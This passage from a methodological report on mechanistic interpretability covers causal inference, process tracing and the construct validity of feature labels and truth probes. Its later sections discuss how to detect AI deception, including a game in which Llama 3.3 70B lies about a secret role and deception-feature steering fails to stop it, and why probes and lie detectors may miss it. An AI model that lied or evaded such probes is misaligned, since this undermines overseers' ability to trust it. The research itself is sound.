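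Philosophers call the max(a, b) case overdetermination. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add together, so removing one component makes a measurable difference. Mueller still objects to treating missed causes as unimportant, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablating one component at a time would then systematically miss those kinds.

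### Self-repair

There is better evidence for self-repair, a partial version of the same problem. When researchers ablate an attention head, later components often make up for part of the loss, as they did when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs.

Mediation analysis can separate an attention head's own contribution from the changes that removing it causes in later heads. The ablation is the treatment, and the later heads' outputs are the mediator. In an invented example, removing a head lowers the logit difference by 3 when the researcher holds the later heads at their normal outputs. This is the direct effect. When the later heads' outputs can change, they add back 2.5, which is the indirect effect. The total effect is therefore a drop of 0.5.

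A researcher who wants to know how the model normally produces its answer needs the direct effect, while a developer who wants to disable the behaviour needs the total effect, which shows that removing this head will achieve little. Neither effect explains why the later heads responded. They may have begun doing something new after the ablation, or they may have been counteracting the ablated head all along, as Ahmad and colleagues found for most of the supposed backup heads they could test.

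Effects can also disappear along a chain. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved it. Similarly, if one component affects a second and the second affects the output, the first may still have no effect on the output. Any claim about the whole chain therefore needs its own evidence, in addition to the evidence for each arrow in the circuit diagram.

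Researchers who keep only the components that affect the output will lose steps that explain how the model produces that output. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. An earlier search had found a feature in the model's attention layers that promotes the next item in a list, but had found no features leading to it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

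### An edit that works for the wrong reason

Researchers sometimes replace a component's activation along only one direction, which they take to represent a concept. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can create an illusion, in which the edit changes the behaviour as expected even though the model does not normally use that direction to produce it.

One invented example is a small network whose output is y = c + 2w. The value of c is 1 for sentence A and −1 for sentence B, while w is 0 for both. A third number, u, is also 1 for A and −1 for B, but no later part of the network uses it. The outputs for the two sentences therefore differ only because of c.

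Now suppose a researcher studies u and w, and tests the direction that gives them equal weight. The pair (u, w) is (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. Replacing A's position along this direction with B's moves A to (0, −1) and changes its output to 1 − 2 = −1, exactly the output for B. Removing the direction makes the output 0 for both sentences, which also seems to confirm that the direction matters.

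In normal operation, u varies without affecting the output, and w stays constant, although changing it could affect the output. In the edit, the difference in u activated a dormant pathway through w. The researcher can expose the mistake here by patching u and w separately, since neither patch changes the output. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, it is much harder to know which directions to separate.

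Whether this matters depends on the researcher's aim. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues, whose method the criticism covered, replied that an explanation found in this way can still help people predict and control a model's behaviour. That is a good defence if the aim is to switch the answer for A to the answer for B. But a developer who wants to correct a fault in how the model tells the sentences apart needs to change c, and the successful patch would point the developer to u and w instead.

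### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Even without dormant pathways, several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, which was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR correctly on their own. When they interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

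Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network, an approach known as causal abstraction. The researcher matches each variable in an algorithm to some of the network's activations and checks that changing either one has the same effect on the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that mediation analysis is a special case of this approach. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so they could not tell from the interventions which algorithm the network used.

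As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from added noise, which provide little evidence for ruling out interpretations. A language model handles far more varied inputs, but it is also much larger, and nobody can count all its possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale to explain why it would.

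Choosing the simplest explanation did not settle the matter in their experiments. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions. Rejecting an explanation of a network just because it has a rival would be too strict.

It is better to require that a conclusion hold for every explanation that passes the tests. If every successful circuit contains the same unit, a claim about that unit does not depend on which circuit is chosen. But a developer who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling one circuit needs to know about the others, because any of them might keep the behaviour going. Anyone who says that a model uses a particular algorithm is also saying that it does not use the alternatives, and should provide evidence for that, for example by finding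 an edit that would have different effects under each algorithm.

### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims to evidence. Pearl's "causal ladder" has three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

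- **Association.** A probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse, which shows only that the information is present.
- **Intervention.** Changing the activations makes refusal more or less likely. This shows an effect on the prompts that the researchers tested, but not that they have found the model's only refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new kinds of attack.
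- **Counterfactual.** The model complied with one particular harmful request, and a certain change to its activations would have made it refuse. This is a claim about that request and may not apply to others.

Activation patching belongs on the middle rung. It can show that changing a set of components is enough to shift the output. Other components might shift it equally well, so the result does not show that the set is necessary or unique.

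Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific edit to a network. If the network runs deterministically, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one component removed and see whether the answer changes. Claims about concepts are still hard to verify. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must decide which activations amount to recognition and what to hold fixed while changing them.

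In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They compared the rung of each method with the rung implied by the claim's wording, treating words such as "encodes" and "computes" as implying the top rung. The wording implied a higher rung than the method's in 53.5% of the claims they could score. The average rate was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in papers on practical applications.

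Language models classified the claims, but they agreed only moderately with each other and may share biases. The scheme also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". It treated "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, although authors may just mean the circuit they found. When the researchers excluded claims that exceeded the evidence only because of such conventions, the rate fell to 47%. They say the figures measure how easily readers could misunderstand a paper, not how reliable its findings are.

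Even a well-supported causal claim may leave open what a component does. Hu and colleagues propose that researchers work through a series of questions:

1. Does a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many units best explain the behaviour?
2. Does the model use the information that researchers can find there?
3. What operation does each component perform?
4. How do the components depend on one another?
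5. What stays the same in other networks or conditions?

Researchers may have to return to an earlier question after answering a later one, and each answer depends on how they made their measurements. For instance, if different training runs produce different heads but the same algorithm, the head was the wrong unit for the explanation. These questions are more useful than the ladder for planning research, because two experiments on the same rung can answer different questions. But Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence is needed to move from one question to the next.

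### Writing the assumptions down

Economists who claim a causal effect are expected to say early in the paper how their data isolate it and what they are assuming. They might assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, and that treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics are otherwise comparable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask interpretability researchers to do the same, whichever theory of causation they prefer.

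Lin and Liu's central point is that "validation is not identification". A faithfulness score describes what happened when researchers edited a model. Researchers need an identification assumption to explain why that result supports one mechanism over its rivals. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three such assumptions: the circuit contains every relevant causal pathway, the patch does not activate normally dormant pathways, and the score captures the behaviour in question. For sparse autoencoders, researchers assume, among other things, that the features are the network's own units of representation. Leask and colleagues found reason to doubt this when they compared two autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same data. About a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one.

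Lin and Liu would require authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how sensitive the results are to it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

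In an audit of ten papers, none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three did so in part. The two papers that did distinguish them mainly criticized existing methods.

A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section in any of them. This result is weak because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and could not have seen a section in the main text. The evidence that such sections are missing therefore comes from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and only one person coded. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this sample cannot show how common the problem is.

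The coders also disagreed about much of the rest. Cohen's kappa was only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, and 0.43 on whether it used a validation score in place of an assumption. The number of papers that made this substitution was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Some judgements in the smaller audit are questionable too. It records no test in the indirect-object paper that could have counted against the claim, although Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would break their circuit and reported finding some.

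That paper still shows how disclosure could help. Wang and colleagues could have listed the assumption that their circuit contained every relevant pathway and put the result of this search beside it. They found large gaps between the circuit and the full model, so the assumption is false in its strict form. Seeing the two together, readers would know to treat the circuit as a partial account without having to work out what the completeness test implied.

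Lin and Liu acknowledge that a compulsory section could turn into boilerplate, and they have no evidence yet that disclosure improves research. Boilerplate is most likely if authors only have to list their assumptions. Economists often can't do more than that, because no data could refute an assumption like sequential ignorability. Researchers with access to a network's parameters can remove components in groups, hold later heads fixed, and patch directions separately, so they should usually be able to test their assumptions and report the results.

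## Process tracing and the explanation of a single output

An average over many prompts does not explain why a model gave one answer. Political scientists have a similar problem explaining single events, such as a revolution or the peaceful end of the Cold War, and many of them use process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines this as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen and analysed in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses. The evidence comes from within the case and includes letters, minutes, interviews and the order of events. The researcher breaks an explanation into a chain of steps and looks for the traces each step should have left.

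### Four tests

Collier distinguishes four tests by whether passing is only necessary for accepting a hypothesis, only sufficient, both or neither. The examples here draw on Kristin Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War, which the philosopher Wang (2026) discusses in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*. Bakke found that foreign fighters built schools and training camps after they arrived in Chechnya and before the insurgents turned to radical tactics such as suicide bombing. The hypothesis in these examples is that the camps caused the change in tactics. Apart from the timing, the evidence is invented.

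- **Straw in the wind.** Passing is neither necessary nor sufficient. If the insurgents began to use the foreigners' slogans, the hypothesis becomes slightly more plausible.
- **Hoop.** Passing is necessary but not sufficient. The camps must have opened before the tactics changed, or the hypothesis is false. It passes this test, but the timing fits many rival explanations too.
- **Smoking gun.** Passing is sufficient but not necessary. In a private letter, a commander writes that he ordered suicide attacks because the camp's instructors had persuaded him. The lack of such a letter would prove little, since few commanders write them.
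- **Doubly decisive.** Passing is both necessary and sufficient. Full and honest minutes of the meeting where the commanders chose their tactics would either confirm the hypothesis and eliminate its rivals, or eliminate the hypothesis.

A single piece of evidence is rarely doubly decisive in social science, so researchers try to get the same result by combining weaker pieces. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer dies from a blow to the head. Hoop tests eliminate two suspects, one of them the trainer himself, and several weaker clues point to the horse. Elimination can find the true explanation only if researchers have included it among the candidates.

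The kind of test a clue provides depends on the assumptions behind it. The trainer had an unusual surgical knife with him. If hardly anyone would carry such a knife innocently, it is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse, but if carrying one is only somewhat unusual, it is a straw in the wind.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends Bayesian tools, which treat necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. Suppose a hypothesis H starts with a probability of 0.5, and a piece of evidence E would appear with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, finding E multiplies the odds of H by 0.9 / 0.1, from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, which raises its probability to 0.9.

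The four tests correspond to different pairs of probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented, and H again starts at 50%.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if H is true | Chance if H is false | Probability of H if the evidence appears | Probability of H if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
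| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |

The rise from 0.5 to 0.9 depends on the figure of 0.1, and therefore on what the researcher means by "not H". Suppose the evidence is that suicide attacks began soon after the camps opened. That timing would be only 10% likely if the camps and the attacks were unrelated, but hardly anyone may believe they were. A more serious rival is that defeats on the battlefield led to both the camps and the attacks, which would also make the timing 90% likely. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the camps and the defeats each end up at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9), or 47%, and only the explanation that the two are unrelated becomes less likely, falling to 5%.

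The gain also disappears if the researcher shaped the hypothesis to fit the evidence. A researcher might have blamed the camps if the attacks followed the camps, foreign money if they followed a payment, and propaganda if they followed a video. One of these explanations will fit almost any sequence of events, whether or not foreigners had any influence. If the chance of finding a fit is 0.9 either way, finding one leaves the probability that foreigners were responsible at 0.5.

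*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) examines several claims by advocates of Bayesian process tracing, including the claim that the order in which a researcher considers the evidence is irrelevant. This is true of Bayes' theorem, but a researcher who tailors a hypothesis to the evidence must then give it the low starting probability it would have had before the evidence was known, which is hard to do honestly after seeing the evidence.

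### Are the probabilities guesses?

Zaks concludes that the method, as it stands, introduces more bias than it corrects. One reason for concern is that the probabilities come from the researcher's own judgement. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show how much the result can depend on that judgement. In their invented example, a researcher has twelve pieces of evidence on whether elites brought an authoritarian leader to power or weak institutions failed to stop him. Nine, including a secret memo, favour the first explanation, and three favour the second. The researcher judges that each ordinary piece is five times as likely under the explanation it favours, and that the memo is 50 times as likely. If the pieces are independent, the combined evidence favours the first explanation by 5⁸ × 50 /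 5³ = 156,250 to 1. A colleague who puts the ratios at 1.5 and 2 gets about 15 to 1.

Experts can differ just as widely over the strength of a clue in a detective story. In "Silver Blaze", some sheep have gone lame because the trainer practised on them before trying to injure the horse. Collier calls the lameness a straw in the wind. According to López and colleagues, Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman use the same clue as an example of a smoking gun and value it at 1,000 to 1.

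Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, defend such numbers as rational degrees of belief given limited information. On this view, a probability does not have to come from a long series of similar wars. A researcher who calls a letter "strong evidence" has also judged how likely the letter would be under each explanation, and readers can dispute that judgement more easily when it is a number. This is a good reason to state the probabilities, but not to trust an answer as precise as 156,250 to 1.

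López and colleagues propose relying on counts instead, because the researcher and the colleague agree that the evidence divides nine to three in favour of the first explanation. They take the first explanation to mean that more than half of all the evidence anyone could have found favours it, and the rival to mean that at most half does. Under the first explanation, the chance of a nine-to-three split is 0.147 if every share above a half is equally likely. Under the rival, the chance is 0.0071 if every share up to a half is equally likely. It rises to 0.0537 if the share is exactly a half, the value most favourable to the rival. The evidence therefore favours the first explanation by between 2.73 and 20.67 to 1, depending on which assumption is made about the rival.

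López and colleagues would set the rival explanation aside if the higher figure is at least 20 and the lower one is above 1. This example only just passes, and it would fail if the search were even 1% more likely to find a favourable document than an unfavourable one. If the memo counts as ten ordinary documents, the search would have to be 2.33 times as likely to find favourable documents for the example to fail.

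This shows readers how biased a search would have to be to change the conclusion. But most of the documents may not support the true explanation. People who plot in secret may leave a hundred misleading papers and one honest memo, and researchers must then decide how many papers the memo should count for, which is the kind of judgement that counting was meant to avoid. Checkel (2024), in *Process Analytics in Political Science*, agrees that Bayesian reasoning has made process tracing more rigorous, but thinks that putting numbers on hypotheses draws attention away from the mechanism and from collecting good data about it.

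### From Dallas to Austin

Interpretability researchers can trace the steps behind one answer with an attribution graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a replacement that imitates the model's MLPs using 30 million features, most of which are inactive at any moment, as in a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added "error nodes" to make up for what the replacement got wrong. The resulting graph shows which features contributed to which others and to the answer. The researchers then removed the unimportant parts and manually grouped related features.

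Lindsey and colleagues prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state was Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. The researchers named both possibilities at the outset. Memorisation is a serious rival explanation because language models do memorise text.

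Nobody seems to have applied process tracing to a network's activations. *Geist in the Machine* (Magee, 2026) comes closest, but it uses written exchanges to study an AI tutor and an internal critic. The classification in this table is therefore original to this report and does not come from Lindsey and colleagues.

| Evidence | Test of the two-step explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Features labelled "Texas" are active | Hoop | The explanation needs them, but "Dallas" could activate them even if the answer was memorised |
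| The graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" | Straw in the wind | The graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the model |
| Suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas" but hardly affects "say a capital" | Hoop | The first step requires it, but it does not show that the answer depends on "Texas" |
| Suppressing "Dallas" makes the model name other state capitals | Straw in the wind | Both explanations start from "Dallas" |
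| Replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the answer to "Sacramento" | Smoking gun, with reservations | A memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento |

The hoop tests are looser than they would be with a perfect instrument, because a failure to find "Texas" features could have meant that the replacement model missed them. Some results of suppressing features are not tests, because the researchers held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so an effect on a feature before that layer had to match the direct effect in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and give most weight to effects on the model's answer.

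The swap is the best evidence because it produced one particular answer. If it had only damaged the model, any wrong answer might have followed. The researchers took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. They had chosen their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any edits, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the result.

The swap shows only what the model can do with an inserted "California". The model might be able to get from a state to its capital and still have answered the Dallas question mostly from memory. A strong enough insertion could also override the remembered answer. In similar swaps with places that were not US states, the researchers sometimes needed stronger insertions to change the answer.

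None of the evidence is doubly decisive, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model used both routes. In the addendum, Collier credits Zaks with showing that rival explanations need not exclude one another. A researcher should therefore compare three hypotheses: only two steps, only the shortcut, and both. The Sacramento result counts against the shortcut-only hypothesis but does little to distinguish the other two. Removing "Texas" without inserting anything and measuring how likely "Austin" remains could help, although other components might make up for the loss.

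### Rerunning a single case

According to Wang, the philosopher Rosa Runhardt objected that Bakke had shown the camps existed but not that they made a difference. To show that they did, Bakke would need evidence about what the insurgents would have done without the camps. Runhardt suggests comparing Chechnya with similar conflicts that had no foreign fighters, but it is hard to say which conflicts are similar enough.

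Wang's partial solution is to examine the details of the outcome, because different causes often produce different versions of the same kind of event. If the bombers used a technique that only the camps taught, that would be evidence that the camps mattered. The answer "Sacramento" is similarly informative.

A researcher studying a network can do directly what Runhardt asks for, by running the same prompt again with one step changed. Anyone with the model's parameters could also extend the Dallas case by repeating the swap for every pair of states and reporting how often it works. This wider test matters because Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from their successes, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

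"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" goes beyond a single case in its study of how the model writes rhyming couplets. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead, the graph for one poem showed features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the second line began. Because this graph suggested that the model plans its rhymes, it could not also confirm that hypothesis. The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. That might only show that a "rabbit" feature makes the word "rabbit" more likely. In a sharper test, they made the edit at different positions in the original poem. It affected the final word only when made at the line break, as one would expect if the model chooses the rhyme there.

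Researchers who study networks can also measure some of the probabilities that historians have to guess. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) asks how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent, and suggests testing this on systems whose design is known. For the Dallas case, researchers could build some small networks that have to combine two facts and others that can only memorise the answer, then make the same swap in both. If the swap produced the matching capital in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the 0.9 and 0.1 in the Bayesian example would be measurements. Researchers would still have to judge whether the same rates hold for a model as large as Haiku.

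## Whether a feature's label names what was measured

The two-step explanation of "Austin" relies on a feature labelled "Texas". If that feature responds to cowboys and oil wells as well as to the state, the explanation needs different wording, however well the swap with "California" worked. Social scientists often have to ask whether a measure captures the concept it is named after, a property many of them call construct validity.

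### From a concept to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels. With democracy as the example, they are:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by "democracy", including fair elections, civil liberties and perhaps economic equality.
2. The systematised concept is the definition that a particular researcher adopts. Joseph Schumpeter, for instance, defined democracy by its procedures and left out the results of its policies.
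3. The indicator is the procedure that produces a score, such as a ten-point scale with rules for awarding points.
4. The scores are the results for particular cases, such as 5 out of 10 for Mexico before 2000.

Someone who thinks Mexico's democracy score is too high may be objecting to the definition of democracy or to the scale. Adcock and Collier count only objections to the scale as a problem of measurement, because nobody can judge a scale without knowing which meaning of democracy it is for. A scale can fail by leaving out part of the definition. Several well-known scholars defined democracy as including universal suffrage, but their indicators covered only men's right to vote. A scale can also fail by including something outside the definition. Tatu Vanhanen measured political competition partly by the share of votes that went to parties other than the largest, and critics replied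 that this measured the structure of the party system.

Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that a name fits:

- **Convergent validity.** The indicator agrees with other indicators of the same concept.
- **Discriminant validity.** The indicator can be told apart from indicators of other concepts. Kenneth Bollen found that voter turnout correlated only weakly with other proposed indicators of democracy, and concluded that it measures participation.
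- **Predictive validity.** The scores predict something outside the definition that is known to be related to the concept. If democracies rarely fight each other, pairs of countries with high scores should rarely be at war.

A measure can be reliable, meaning it gives the same result each time, and still have the wrong label. Two researchers who scored countries' democracy by official turnout would agree almost perfectly, but both would rank the Soviet Union, which regularly reported turnout above 99%, among the most democratic countries.

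Hanna Wallach and colleagues applied this scheme to AI in *Position*, a 2025 paper arguing that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement challenge. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A team first decides which groups to consider and what counts as demeaning, such as comparing people to animals, before deciding who will count such passages and how. Members of those groups can dispute the definition without knowing anything about machine learning. *Position* criticizes machine-learning researchers for tending to skip defining what they measure. Benchmarks of "mathematical reasoning", for example, start from different ideas of what it is, so their scores may not measure the same thing.

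Their subject is the capabilities, behavior and effects of AI systems, not what happens inside them. Anyone can read an output and judge whether it is demeaning, but an activation means nothing to a reader until somebody has connected it to text. The four levels still apply to features and probes, because people name these too.

### What a "deception" feature might measure

The background concept of deception includes lying, bluffing and misleading by omission. Researchers have systematised it in different ways. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) counts a model as deceptive when it deliberately gives a factually wrong answer to a prompt that requires one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) establishes a model's "default belief" by asking it a question five times while it acts as an ordinary assistant. It counts any answer that contradicts this belief as a lie, even if the model is playing a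 character. Neither definition requires anyone to be misled, although many people would consider that essential to deception.

The indicator is the feature's activation. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) looks for the features that differ most between prompts with truthful and deceptive instructions, and calls them "deception-associated". These features separate the two sets of prompts well, but they may be responding to the instruction rather than the lie. Researchers could check by measuring the features when the model is told to lie but doesn't, when it lies without being told to, and when it honestly summarizes a story about a con man. A feature for the model's own deception should be active only in the second case.

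*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested such labels with a game in which Llama 3.3 70B had a secret role and lied about it. Turning the features labelled as deception-related down to their minimum did not stop the lies. The paper suggests that the automatic labels may be inaccurate, or that the autoencoder missed the mechanism behind the lies. Another possibility is that the features detect deception but don't cause it. The result is therefore good evidence against using these features to control lying, but weaker evidence against their labels. A better test of the labels would be whether the features are active when the model lies in the game and inactive when it tells the truth.

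### A truth probe that tracks common belief

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France". The probe classifies every new statement of this kind correctly, so the researcher calls it a truth probe. But nearly everyone believes the true statements and rejects the false ones, so a probe that detected common belief would classify them just as well.

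In this table, T is 1 if a statement is true and B is 1 if most people believe it. The probes and their scores are invented.

| Statement | Truth probe, T | Mixed probe, T + 0.8B | Belief probe, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Rome is the capital of France | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ostriches bury their heads in the sand | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun | 1 | 1 | 0 |

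The statements about France cannot distinguish the probes. The other two statements show that the belief probe does not measure truth, because it ranks a myth above a surprising fact. The mixed probe's flaw is harder to detect. It scores all true statements at least 1 and all false ones at most 0.8, so it ranks them all correctly, although belief affects its score almost as much as truth does. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses this algebra to show that perfect accuracy cannot establish what a probe measures. The researcher has to compare statements that are equally true or equally false, such as the two false ones here, whose scores differ by 0.8.

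Several kinds of contrast case would help:

- **Popular myths**, such as the claim that carrots greatly improve night vision. A truth probe should give them low scores and a belief probe high ones.
- **Myths that people believe to different degrees.** In a survey in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), participants rated their belief that people learn best in their preferred learning style at 85 out of 100 on average, and their belief that body language easily gives liars away at 63. Both claims are misconceptions, so a truth probe should score them about equally.
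- **Facts that most people doubt**, such as the one about Venus.
- **True denials**, such as "Ostriches do not bury their heads in the sand". These need a separate check, because a probe may respond to the word "not". *Social Priors* (2026) reports such a check, in which a truth probe separated true from false perfectly among both affirmative and negated statements.
- **Calculations that few people have ever done**, such as 37 × 43 = 1,591 and 37 × 43 = 1,581. A belief probe has nothing to go on here. The test is fair only if the model can do the calculation.
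- **Beliefs from another era**, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that truth probes probably capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide some evidence about this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, although they were studying something else. They had Llama 3.3 70B play characters from the past and used a truth probe to score false statements on the same topics, some that each character would have believed and some that the character would have rejected. The believed falsehoods kept higher scores relative to the rejected ones for all 15 characters, whether they prompted or fine-tuned the model. Both groups of statements are false, so the probe must respond to something besides truth.

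After fine-tuning, the believed falsehoods averaged 0.43 on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning accounted for only 0.05 of that. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude from the small rise that role play hardly changes what the model represents as true. They acknowledge that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. If it tracks a mixture of truth, coherence and likelihood, it could still detect a change in the model, but researchers could not tell from it which of these had changed.

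A probe that is valid for one model may also be invalid for another. Political scientists face the same problem when they compare countries. One study of political participation counted party membership in four countries but campaign work in the United States, where membership means something different. Similarly, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model. In a version of Llama trained to be misaligned, the new truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the old one (1 would mean the same direction).

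Klein measured how strongly an irrelevant attribute can affect a probe, using concepts that are easier to label than truth. One set of probes predicted whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service. In the training data, opinions of the food matched opinions of the service 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food. Among the probes for Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between scores for good and bad service.

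Accuracy did not help to identify the better probes, because the more accurate ones were less sensitive to the irrelevant attribute in some settings and more sensitive in others. When Klein trained probes on data in which the two attributes were unrelated, most of the systematic effect disappeared. The study covers only simple linear probes on two fairly small models, and the language models that checked the edits often disagreed with each other. Training on such data is practical for restaurant reviews but harder for truth, because it requires many myths and many doubted facts that the model itself judges correctly.

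### Labels that language models write and score

An autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. A program collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and the language model describes what they have in common. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats labels made in roughly this way as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

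Another language model then scores the label. In simulation, it uses the label to predict the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, it predicts which passages contain something the label describes. In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in each passage, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label.

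Features found in random networks can also earn good scores. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) raised the more basic doubt of whether a scorer needs the label at all. Chen wrote simple rules that ignore the label and the text and use only how a program assembled the test. The data came mainly from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, and from a set of neurons that OpenAI released in 2023. The fuzzing scores in the table average the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on the others, so guessing earns 0.5. The simulation scores are correlations.

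| Test | What gives the answer away | Simple rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Passages that do not activate the feature have more marks (3.6 against 1.9 on average) | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 small | Activation usually peaks at the middle token of the passage | 0.720 | 0.478 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL | The file lists the five most strongly activating passages first | 0.227 | 0.160 |

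The rule that scored 0.969 had an advantage because Chen supplied it with the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A rule without this information scored 0.905, but Chen had found it after looking at the data, so Chen froze the rule and preregistered a test on 500 new features. In that test it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. Chen had too few stored runs from a second model, Gemma, to determine whether the same rule outperforms the language models there. Chen also found the rule based on file order after looking at the data, and never tested it on new data.

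These results do not show that the language models used the shortcuts. When Chen matched the marks in both kinds of passage, the mark-counting rule's score fell to chance, but a Llama model's score fell by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used the position of the marks, since it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked.

A preregistered test also failed to show that the shortcuts change which features rank highest. This is only mildly reassuring, because when Chen deliberately planted a similar clue, it raised the scores but barely changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test could detect a real distortion. Published rankings of autoencoders may therefore be sound even though the level of a score provides little information about the label.

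Chen also built cleaner passages, cut at random positions. On these, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with another feature's label, so the labels carry information. But a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variance in activations. Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence for a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label, and if the score with the wrong label does not beat them.

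Even a label that passes this test may be wrong. "Deception" and "keeping secrets" could predict nearly the same activations, because passages about one are often about the other. To choose between them, the scorer would need passages about each that don't involve the other. A program that collects only the strongest activations doesn't select for such passages.

### Five kinds of validity

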